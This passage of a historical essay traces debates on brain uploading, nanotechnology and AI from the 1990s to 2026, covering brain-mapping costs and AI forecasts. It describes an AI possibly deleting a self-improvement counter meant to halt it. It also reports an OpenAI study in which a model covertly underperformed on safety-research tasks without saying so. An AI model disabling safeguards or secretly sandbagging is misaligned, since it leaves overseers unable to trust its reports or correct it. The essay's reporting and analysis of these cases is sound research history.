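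Under the new dates, den Otter would have to survive only four years of nanotechnology before he could upload, instead of twenty-five. He planned to escape into space during those years, perhaps after waiting in a bunker in Australia while a spaceship grew. But on Yudkowsky's schedule, the weapons would arrive three months before the spaceships, and there would never be a defence against those weapons. Yudkowsky also doubted that ordinary people would get spaceships at all. He expected the US government to confiscate the first assemblers, and then either conquer the world or lose control of the secret and face a nuclear attack.

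He had been accusing Zyvex, a company trying to build an assembler, of being naive about military uses, and he ended by wondering whether he was being just as stupid about AI. He wrote that perhaps any technology capable of saving the world could blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a seed AI would pass from harmless to uncontrollable too quickly for anyone to use it as a weapon, but he added that disaster is sometimes unavoidable.

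Neither man changed his mind. In September den Otter wrote that everyone would probably die whether they sabotaged each other or he let Yudkowsky carry on. By November he put the chance that a fully rational AI would kill everybody at ["99.something" percent]. Yudkowsky replied that when two people disagree about something neither can check, the one who is 99 percent sure is more likely to be totally wrong than the one who is 70 percent sure.

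The British writer Charlie Stross joined in at the end of that month and found the framework disturbing. He didn't see why uploads should threaten anyone soon, because there would be plenty of computing power until the superintelligences had grown enormously, which might take many years. He also doubted that anyone knew enough to say whether uploading was possible. If neurons did much of their computing internally, in the tiny tubes that support the cell, estimates of the brain's power could be too low by a factor of ten billion to a trillion. With computers doubling in power every two years, that would delay uploads by 66 to 80 years. Stross pointed out that, if so, any superintelligence would also be less far ahead of humans.

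## 2000 to 2016: the argument is recast as a question of safety

In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that nobody could improve the odds of a friendly superintelligence by being careful. Less than two years later he was writing a manual on how to improve those odds. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 2000, announced the draft on the Extropians list. The draft was 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of his AI design document.

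The formal version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared in June 2001. It treated an AI's motives as design decisions that its programmers had to get right. Yudkowsky still thought selfishness was an evolved trait that a designed mind needn't have, but he no longer thought that leaving it out was enough. He discussed a machine that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the Solar System into computers, killing everyone. He wrote that people see at once that this is unfriendly because they have complicated mental machinery for making such judgements, and that an AI would have to understand that machinery too.

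One of Yudkowsky's simpler safeguards was a counter. An AI that normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself per day would stop improving itself and call for help after 50,000 improvements without a programmer's approval, and would shut down at 51,000. He called this a makeshift solution. A few very large improvements could slip past the counter, and a clever enough AI might delete it, perhaps innocently, thinking it was a bug. He argued that beyond a certain point, a safeguard works only if the AI agrees with the reasons for it.

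In this plan, people would get uploading from a friendly AI. Once the AI had developed nanotechnology, it would let everyone choose either to stay on Earth or to upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System. This is rather like den Otter's synchronised uploading, with an AI to keep the peace. Yudkowsky expected one AI to watch over everything, because if many superintelligences each ruled their own territory, one of them would eventually attack the others. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

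### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky later asked people to redirect their links to a newer introduction, the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In it, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that an AI could be deadly without hating anyone, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

He also discussed the idea of uploading people first, slowly making them smarter, and leaving superintelligence to them. He thought it was very unlikely to happen in time. Most of his reasons had already come up on the Extropians list: nanotechnology would help AI designers too, neuroscientists would learn a great deal about the brain before anyone could copy one, and an upload might go mad if somebody tried to improve it. He added that a computer that faithfully copies the brain's messy biology needs far more power than the brain.

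He argued that somebody would have built an AI by then. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the 747.

The comparison works well against improved uploads, but Hanson's uploads didn't need improving to change the world. Thousands of copies of an ordinary lawyer would do that without anybody understanding how lawyers think. The points about nanotechnology and neuroscience do apply to unimproved uploads, but they show only that AI designers would have good tools by then, and Hanson thought the designers lacked ideas more than tools.

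Yudkowsky had also become more generous about human motives. In 1999 he had trusted an AI more than a person because its mind would be simpler. Now he wrote that a nice human already has all the moral complexity that makes a decision friendly, but that an AI could be designed to stay stable while it changed itself. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans built a friendly AI before anyone else got the chance. But he saw little sense in holding AI back for them, because one group can speed up a technology, while slowing one down takes nearly everyone's cooperation.

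### A table instead of a number

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day workshop on what it would take to copy a brain. Merkle, Leitl, Freitas and Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They borrowed a rule from Szabo, who had argued that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them.

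They defined a simulation as a model with only some of a system's properties, and an emulation as a model with all the relevant ones. Like Merkle, they didn't require an emulated brain to make exactly the same choices as the original, as long as the model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise.

That leaves the question of which properties are relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a general description of mental functions down to quantum physics, and estimated the computing power for most of them:

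| What the model tracks | Operations a second | When a $1 million computer could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Also the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
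| Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| The behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most people at the workshop expected the right level to lie somewhere between the second row and the fourth.

The table helps show what the older estimates had assumed. Hanson's 1994 figure of 10¹⁵ would be enough only if averages over groups of neurons will do. Sandberg's 1999 estimate of 10¹⁸ matches the row for individual neurons. Between the second row and the fourth, the requirement grows ten-million-fold but the date moves by only 25 years, because the dates are based on the assumption that computers would get about ten times better every three and a half years. At half that rate after 2008, 2044 would become 2080.

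These dates are for the hardware alone, not the scan or the models of the brain's parts. Shulman took Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates to mean that uploads might be feasible by about the middle of the century. They gave no comparable date for AI because, like Merkle in 1989, they saw no clear way to measure how far away it was.

### "Emulations Go Foom"

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their old argument on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, as people now call it, was mostly about whether one AI could suddenly leave everyone else behind, or "go foom". On 22 November, in a post called "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson asked whether the first company to make an upload could do that. He thought events would go roughly like this:

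1. A project with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to the world, but nobody would risk that much on it. Once the price falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade.
2. One group produces an upload that is clearly sane and cooperative but costs too much to be useful. The news attracts enormous investment, and the leader is at most about a year ahead.
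3. The groups look for shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the upload stays sane. Costs drop by several powers of ten, then fall more slowly.
4. Somebody starts selling uploads once they cost much less than the workers they replace. It may not be the group that made the first one.
5. The whole economy speeds up and settles into a new, faster rate of growth.

The leaders might make trillions, and their country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson didn't think they could take over, because information about new methods would leak to their rivals.

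Shulman answered in a post of his own the same day. He argued that a project with a cheap upload could copy its own best engineers and put them to work on making uploads cheaper. He described this with an equation in which s is what the project knows about improving uploads, h is its hardware, and e is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

s′ = h × e(s)

The outcome depends on how much e rises as s grows. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often. If e rises only with the square root of s, ten times the hardware eventually gives about a hundred times the knowledge, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman expected a government to seize the project and give it much of the nation's computing power. The extra computing power could produce a big lead in either case, but only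 the first case looks much like an explosion. Nobody can measure e before uploads exist.

Hanson called it a basic economic confusion to think that a company could do research more cheaply by using its own uploads. He argued that the company would give up the rent that others would have paid for them. Yudkowsky replied that the company would get its researchers at wholesale prices while its rivals paid retail.

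Hanson is right if the leader rents out its uploads, because rivals can then hire them, but Shulman's leader prevents this by keeping its uploads secret. The leader would still need money in the meantime, so Shulman suggested that the uploads could write music, novels and computer games, which the company would sell online without saying who had made them.

Yudkowsky thought that engineers who could make an upload a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would also know enough to make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first upload would include far more detail than it needed. That is a reasonable answer for the early efficiency gains, since it is easier to find out that a detail doesn't matter than to invent a better brain.

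Shulman also asked when AI would come into the story. He imagined an upload that does a hundred years of AI study in eight hours, about 110,000 times human speed, and then splits into a million copies. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson said he had deliberately left other forms of machine intelligence out of his post.

### A government made of copies

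In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman argued that groups of copies willing to be deleted could outcompete uploads who want to live. Such a superorganism could also run experiments that nobody else would agree to. It could train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could try changes to the brain like those made by drugs or surgery, most of which would do harm, and keep the few that helped.

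Shulman cited a survey to show that some people might accept this. It asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Shulman admitted that the survey didn't ask about being deleted while other copies carry on. He thought loyalty might be enough to make people accept that anyway, since a soldier who would die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times.

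He also described how such groups could keep treaties. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and each is governed by copies of one person. They set up inspection teams whose members come from both sides and can send only short public messages. Each inspector regularly reverts to an earlier saved copy of itself, so none can bring home military secrets. If enough governments joined, they would in effect become a single world authority.

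Shulman thought this could prevent a race in which uploads must accept dangerous changes to their minds or lose their livelihoods. The same methods could also make a dictatorship permanent, with a loyal copy to watch each citizen and no risk that the police would become disloyal.

In Hanson's competitive economy, uploads cooperate mostly through property and contracts. He added in *Shulman On Superorgs* that uploads would already need property rights to protect them from other people's copies, and that using the same rights within a family of copies would cost little. But a government that wants a perfectly loyal army isn't competing in a market, so it can tolerate inefficiency.

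Shulman advised choosing and testing the first uploads carefully so that any groups they formed would be benevolent, but this requires the people choosing them to be benevolent too.

### Surviving twice

If uploads soon build AI, as Shulman expected, putting uploads first doesn't avoid the dangers of AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called uploading "not a stable resting point", but said it might help people build a safe AI. Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If uploads come first, he argued, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions, the arrival of uploads and then of AI, instead of only the second.

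Let *a* be the chance of surviving AI if it comes first, *u* the chance of surviving the arrival of uploads, and *b* the chance of surviving AI after that. Uploads first is the safer order only if

u × b > a

All the probabilities in these examples are invented:

| Invented case | a | u | b | u × b | Safer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous, and uploads help a lot | 40% | 80% | 75% | 60% | Uploads first |
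| AI is very dangerous, and uploads help a little | 40% | 80% | 45% | 36% | AI first |
| People would handle AI fairly well anyway | 85% | 90% | 92% | 83% | AI first |

In the second and third cases, uploads make AI safer, but not by enough to offset the risk of developing them. If *u* is lower than *a*, developing uploads first can't be safer, even if they make AI perfectly safe. Bostrom concluded that developing uploads first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how well ordinary humans would manage AI.

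Hanson was fairly optimistic about *u*. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he compared humans in a world of uploads to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings. But Shulman had pointed out in the 2008 debate that most genocides of the past century targeted unusually prosperous minorities. Retirees also have children and grandchildren in the workforce, while most humans in Hanson's economy would have none there.

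As for *b*, uploads might learn to govern very fast minds before they had to deal with stranger ones, and could put an enormous amount of work into AI safety. Speed alone wouldn't help, because other uploads could be making AI more powerful. If both kinds of research go a thousand times faster, safety researchers get no more thinking done before AI arrives. They gain only if somebody can assign a larger share of the uploads to safety, which Shulman's coordinated copies could do much more easily than Hanson's competing firms.

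The great deal of computing power needed to run billions of uploads might make the risk from AI worse. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that more computing power makes an AI easier to build but not obviously easier to make friendly.

### The wrong kind of brain

Funding brain research to get uploads first might produce another kind of AI instead. Engineers who understand part of how a brain works could use that knowledge to build a machine that isn't a copy of anybody, often called *neuromorphic AI*. Drexler had described a similar machine in 1986, and Merkle had expected brain maps to help AI designers. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the useful applications of partial results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated the same possibility as a reason to be wary of promoting uploads.

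Neuromorphic AI could be especially dangerous because its makers would only half understand the parts they borrowed from the brain. It would have neither the motives of a particular person, as an upload would, nor carefully designed motives.

Take the first case in the table, where uploads first gives a 60 percent chance of survival and ordinary AI gives 40 percent. Suppose the chance with neuromorphic AI is only 20 percent, and that a big push for uploads has a chance *q* of producing neuromorphic AI first. The push then gives an overall chance of

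(1 − q) × 60% + q × 20%

If *q* is one half, this comes to 40 percent, and the push achieves nothing. If *q* is higher, the push does harm. This calculation is generous to the push because it assumes that the push never loses to ordinary AI.

Supporters of uploads could reply that a hurried AI company can neglect its product's motives, whereas an upload that works at all should have roughly human ones. This reply has some merit, but the companies Hanson described also took every shortcut they could find, and a sanity test might not detect that an upload had become a little less kind.

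### From the article to *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson kept the core of his 1994 argument, including his predictions that uploads would arrive before designed AI and that wages would collapse.

In the book, Hanson was more specific about timing, guessing that uploads were about a century away. He thought the economy might then double every month or faster, instead of every 18 months as in his earlier model, because existing factories could produce machinery worth as much as their own in one to three months. He expected the age of uploads to last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

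Most of the new material is about daily life. Hanson had worked out some of it for his 2012 talk:

- Uploads can hold meetings in virtual reality as long as nobody notices the signal delay. At 16 times human speed they have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other, and at 256 times within about 60. Fast uploads would therefore crowd into the centres of cities.
- A plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and remembers an easy life, though about 99 percent of the plumber's total running time went on work.
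- In a firm of 341 people, one manager who runs 21 times faster could replace the top 21.
- Uploads who are no longer useful could retire at a thousandth of their old speed, which costs very little, and watch the future rush past.

In 1994 Hanson wrote mostly about individuals deciding whether to make another copy. The book gives a bigger role to "copy clans", which might borrow money, take legal responsibility and vote as units. These clans are slightly closer to Shulman's superorganisms, though they still trade and compete.

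Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), was willing to grant the technology but said that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book much more but raised a problem for anyone who hopes that uploads will stay human. Hanson allowed for small "tweaks" to their minds, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander thought that employers would soon go much further. They could give an upload the effects of a stimulant in only the parts of the brain where it helps, or take control of the upload's sense of reward. The result would be workers who are unable and unwilling to think about anything except their jobs.

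Hanson had answered this kind of objection in the 2012 talk. He was describing an early period, when an upload is a black box that a buyer must take or leave whole. He didn't deny that people might later learn to take minds apart and recombine them.

It is fair for Hanson to limit his forecast to the early period, but that period could be very short. Uploaded neuroscientists running at a thousand times human speed would do a century of work in about five weeks, and they could experiment on saved copies of willing subjects. If that were enough to learn how to edit a mind, most of the age of uploads would come after the period Hanson described.

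Alexander also questioned whether uploads would come first. Surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Hanson preferred his informal conversations with experienced researchers, which suggested progress so slow that human-level AI would take centuries, but he didn't ask neuroscientists for a similar estimate of progress towards uploads. He also argued that extra funding wouldn't speed AI up much, because research progress usually grows more slowly than spending. Alexander found that the study Hanson cited for this was about government spending on crop research.

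## 2000 to 2026: how the forecasts turned out

By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler or uploaded a person, and AI had come much further than nanotechnology or uploading. In the table, "open" means the date hasn't passed. For his dates, Yudkowsky assumed that progress would continue at its 1999 pace, without a singularity.

| Author | Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
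| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers and related technology spread worldwide | 1996 to 2036 | Open, but nobody has built an assembler |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology | 2015 | No |
| Finney, 1999 | Nanotechnology and AI both stay about twenty years away | None | Right about nanotechnology, wrong about AI |
| Moravec, 1989 | A supercomputer does ten trillion instructions a second | About 2010 | Yes, by 2002 |
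| Moravec, 1989 | A personal computer does the same | About 2029 | Yes, by about 2017 |
| Merkle, 1993 | A cubic centimetre of computer does 10¹⁶ operations a second and stores 10¹⁸ bits | Early 21st century | No |
| Merkle, 1989 | A map of every cell and synapse in a human brain for under $1 billion | 1999 to 2009 | No, only about a millionth of one |
| Leitl, 1998 | A realistic computer model of a worm | Before 2030 | Open, with partial models |
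| Merkle, 1993 | Uploading | "A few decades" | Not after 33 years |
| den Otter, 1999 | Full uploading, if nanotechnology arrives in 2015 | 2020 | No, and neither did nanotechnology |
| Sandberg, 1998 | A human upload, with help from nanotechnology | Some years after 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Uploading for a few people, then for the average person | 2040 and 2060 | Open |
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads before designed AI | None | Almost certainly wrong |
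| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots with most human abilities | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transhuman AI | 2020 | No |
| Brown, 1999 | Superintelligence, if seed AI is fairly easy | 2010 to 2030 | Open |

### Faster computers, no assemblers

Computing power grew faster than Moravec forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion operations a second in 2002, and by 2017 a graphics card for about $700 could do the same. These are floating-point operations, not quite the operations Moravec counted, but both machines arrived years ahead of his dates, which leaves room for the difference.

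Later forecasters were too optimistic. In a 2008 table, Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that a $1 million computer would do 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the useful speed of Nvidia's H100 chip for brain simulation as 67 trillion operations a second. The chips cost about $30,000 each, so $1 million buys 33 of them, with a combined speed about 1/450 of the forecast.

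Ordinary chip factories produced all this. Sandberg had expected uploaders to need nanotechnology for their computers, but the hardware has kept improving without it.

Drexler expected engineers to start toward assemblers by designing proteins, and that step has gone well. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Chemists also learned to fold DNA into chosen shapes, and in 2017 a group in Manchester made a molecular arm that could build any one of four molecules. These advances are still very far from an assembler that can build almost any stable structure.

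Nobody found a way to get from there to the tougher machines that were supposed to come next. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that ribosomes build proteins without fingers. Smalley answered that living things do their chemistry in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

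Smalley's objection doesn't show that assemblers are impossible, since Drexler never claimed that they would pick up atoms one by one with the kind of fingers Smalley described. But Drexler had no experiment that settled the matter either. A US National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such machines would work.

Funding was probably at least as big a problem. Chip makers could use the sales of each generation of chips to fund the next, but a half-finished assembler is worth very little. The US government's nanotechnology programme mostly paid for materials, electronics and medicine. Zyvex, the company Yudkowsky had worried about, ended up with equipment for removing hydrogen atoms from silicon surfaces.

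Finney predicted some of this. In January 1999, players in an online prediction game expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s. Finney wrote that it would keep running into problems and that something unanticipated would transform the world instead, as the internet had. He suggested biotechnology, perhaps with immortality in a pill by 2015.

### Mapping brains with knives and microscopes

Brain scanning also advanced without nanotechnology. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle had urged researchers to start at once on a small nervous system, such as a fruit fly's. Researchers finished mapping the adult fly's brain in 2024, 35 years after the paper.

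*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fly map contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. In a 2018 pilot, each neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. Better software cut this to about 19 minutes.

In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes that system as a set of local circuits that work together, with less central control than biologists had assumed. This complicates any plan to upload only the brain.

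Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but software detected the synapses and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size and has around 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

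Merkle's basic arithmetic has held up surprisingly well. He chose voxels 10 nanometres wide, and researchers still use about that size. His count of 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels, at two bytes each, comes to 2.6 × 10²¹ bytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect between 2 and 2.8 × 10²¹ for a human brain. His estimates of time and money look much worse:

| | Merkle, 1989 | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
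| Microscope time | 3,000 microscope-years | 190,000 with electron microscopes, perhaps 16,000 with improved light microscopes |
| Cost | About $800 million, or a little over $2 billion in 2026 money | $4 billion to $100 billion |

Merkle's plan required each microscope to scan about 14 billion voxels a second. Today's best electron microscopes, which use many beams at once, scan 100 to 200 million. Merkle calculated that the beam could supply enough electrons for his plan, but nobody has built a machine whose other parts can keep up.

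Merkle also left out the cost of human checking, because he expected software to trace the cells without help. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human corrections would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that cuts the human work about eightyfold. Merkle was probably right that software would solve the problem, but he expected it much sooner.

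The two ends of the current cost range rest on different assumptions. If software does nearly all the checking and equipment prices stay the same, Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. The LessWrong post gets a similar figure for electron microscopes. The post's $4 billion estimate is for light microscopes and relies on *expansion microscopy*, in which a gel swells the tissue to 16 to 24 times its width so that ordinary light can show the synapses. That figure is more of a target, because nobody has yet combined the fastest of these microscopes with the best way of preparing the tissue.

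Expansion microscopy also suits Merkle's suggestion that a dozen stains of different colours might let researchers "color code" individual neurons. A method called Bitbow now does something similar in flies. It puts five fluorescent proteins in three parts of the cell, which gives fifteen markers that can each be on or off, and therefore 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, distinct labels. The research organisation E11 Bio hopes that a related method will make it affordable to map whole mouse brains.

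Mapping a brain still costs far more per neuron than Merkle budgeted. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Merkle's budget works out at just under one cent per human neuron.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

Work on the worm *C. elegans* shows how little researchers can do with a wiring diagram alone. Biologists have had one for the worm since 1986 and have made about ten more since then. Later projects similar to Leitl's Cyberworm can make a simulated worm crawl. But in BAAIWorm, which the LessWrong post describes as the most advanced model, the connection strengths never change, so the worm can't learn.

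To set those strengths correctly, researchers need to record the neurons' activity. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's 300 or so neurons while it is held still. When it crawls, they capture less than a third, because it twists into shapes that no software can track. Leitl was wrong to think that the remaining work needed mostly drudgery and money.

A fly model has done better in some ways. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, using the new map. It works like this:

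- Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.
- The map supplies the connections and the number of synapses in each. A separate program predicts which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
- One number, the same everywhere, sets how strongly a synapse affects the next cell. The researchers chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

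They then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model got 91 percent of 164 predictions right. That is impressive for a model with only one adjustable number, though the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well. The model's neurons do nothing until stimulated, and the model leaves out hormones, learning and the direct electrical connections between cells.

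In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, attached this brain to a simulated body. The Decoder reported the company's claim under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns contact with virtual sugar or dust into signals to the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, and reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers, which the team trained to imitate a real fly's walk, turn those commands into leg movements. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the fly sees has almost no effect on what it does.

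The Eon fly finds food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon got a simulated fly to walk with the wiring of a worm's nervous system, using a trained network to connect the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. A realistic walk is therefore very weak evidence that the simulated brain is right, because the trained parts can produce most of the movement. The 164 predictions are much better evidence. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Shiu partly agreed with the critics and said the Eon fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

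Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it does what the original does for the same internal reasons. By that standard, the simulation of the fly's feeding circuit arguably qualifies, but the simulation of its walking doesn't.

Learning may be the hardest thing for uploaders to reproduce. Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapses change over hours or days. The LessWrong post argues that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first, then drift like someone on a long course of drugs. In a similar scenario that Sandberg imagined in 1998, the first upload suffered from badly tuned serotonin receptors.

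Nobody has read a memory from a dead brain in more than a trivial sense, either. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a still unclaimed $100,000 prize for the first person to do it. Donaldson complained in 1990 that nobody knew which physical changes store long-term memories.

Computers are closer to ready. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of a real brain's speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan that showed only details vastly larger than a cell. The Extropians were right that powerful hardware would arrive before anyone knew how to run a mind on it.

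Schons guesses that the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. Schons presumably expects prices to fall, since the map alone would cost $100 billion at current prices. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, as Merkle did in 1993.

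These forecasts also describe a different kind of emulation from the one Merkle wanted. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains and represent nobody in particular. It would therefore lack the main attraction of an upload, which was that it would have the motives of a person somebody had chosen to trust.

### AI came from human writing

AI now does some of the work of improving itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) examined internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

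The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that happens, it will fall within Vinge's window and less than ten years after Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020.

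Uploads could still come first, as Hanson suggested, only if AI stalled for decades while brain research advanced quickly. His 1994 argument depended on designed AI being extremely hard, and he was right that nobody would soon understand intelligence well enough to write it down. Uploading was meant to avoid that problem, but AI researchers found a way around it too.

They did it with *language models*, which start as large artificial neural networks. Developers train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and after each mistake the training program slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside it. They then train it further on tasks, rewarding good answers. They do all this without copying a brain or writing down how the model should think.

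Language models are designed AI in the broad sense, but most of the debate was about either a copied person or a mind whose makers had worked out its architecture and motives, and they are neither. Moravec probably came closest to predicting them in 1989, when he described a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that learned to predict its owner's every response. A language model learns to do something similar from the text of millions of writers.

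Zanichelli and colleagues explain why training a language model on a person's writing isn't uploading. Suppose somebody trains a model on a person's diary and asks it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. The model will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. A true emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't. The same objection applies to the "soft uploading" that some of the old Extropians still hope for, in which a future superintelligence reconstructs people from their digital records.

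AI abilities also arrived in an unexpected order. Drexler thought that automated engineering might be easier than conversation good enough to pass the Turing test. But Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took one model for the human 73 percent of the time, and AI still could not do most engineering unaided. Moravec expected robots to master seeing and moving before they could reason like people. He was right that reasoning is easier for machines than housework, but he wrongly concluded from this that robotics would reach human-level intelligence first.

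### Which expectations about values and speed survive

Yudkowsky worried in 2001 that an AI might turn the Solar System into computers because it lacked the mental machinery humans use to see why that would be wrong. Today's language models can usually explain why it would be. The LessWrong post argues that models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of human values, and that an upload would add little to it.

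However, a model can learn what people value and still not act on it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16 percent when they were described as capability work, without saying that it was holding back. Some of the work involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work.

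OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. So the model may have had a reasonable scruple and still acted in a way that would make a human colleague hard to trust. Human writing is too simple an explanation for both the scruple and the behavior, because the gap grew during later training and OpenAI never found the exact cause.

Language models fit neither side's hopes very well. Supporters of uploading wanted familiar motives in a mind that nobody had tampered with, but companies extensively retrain language models after the models have learned from human writing. Yudkowsky wanted to read a mind's source code before he trusted it. He could learn almost nothing about a language model's motives from its code, because they depend on billions of trained numbers. Researchers can examine those numbers and rerun the model as often as they like, which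 they can't do with a person, but they understand only part of what they find.

Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that a self-improving AI would go through "a sharp snap from prehuman to posthuman intelligence". METR's evidence supports the idea that AI can speed up AI research, but so far progress has taken years, thousands of people and enormous amounts of hardware, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Progress could still become much more sudden, and the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests that it may soon be clear whether it will.

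The old estimates of how fast an upload would think look far too high for the first ones. Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, thought that an upload on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than a person. The LessWrong post puts the limit at about five times human speed, for these reasons:

- One upload needs about 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory.
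- The model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish before any of them can go on.
- At five times human speed, each update has to take no more than 20 millionths of a second. The calculation for the neurons takes about 11, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for messages between chips.
- At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 millionths of a second, so even the calculation doesn't fit.

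Drexler had assumed that engineers would shrink the brain into a coffee mug, with its parts closer together. On present hardware, an upload would fill a large data centre. Better chips or a simpler model of the brain could change these limits, but assemblers no longer look like a quick way to remove them.

At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips to run the upload would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. Hanson's economics of cheap copying therefore applies to AI much sooner than to uploads, except that the model's owner keeps the income.

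### What the old Extropians say now

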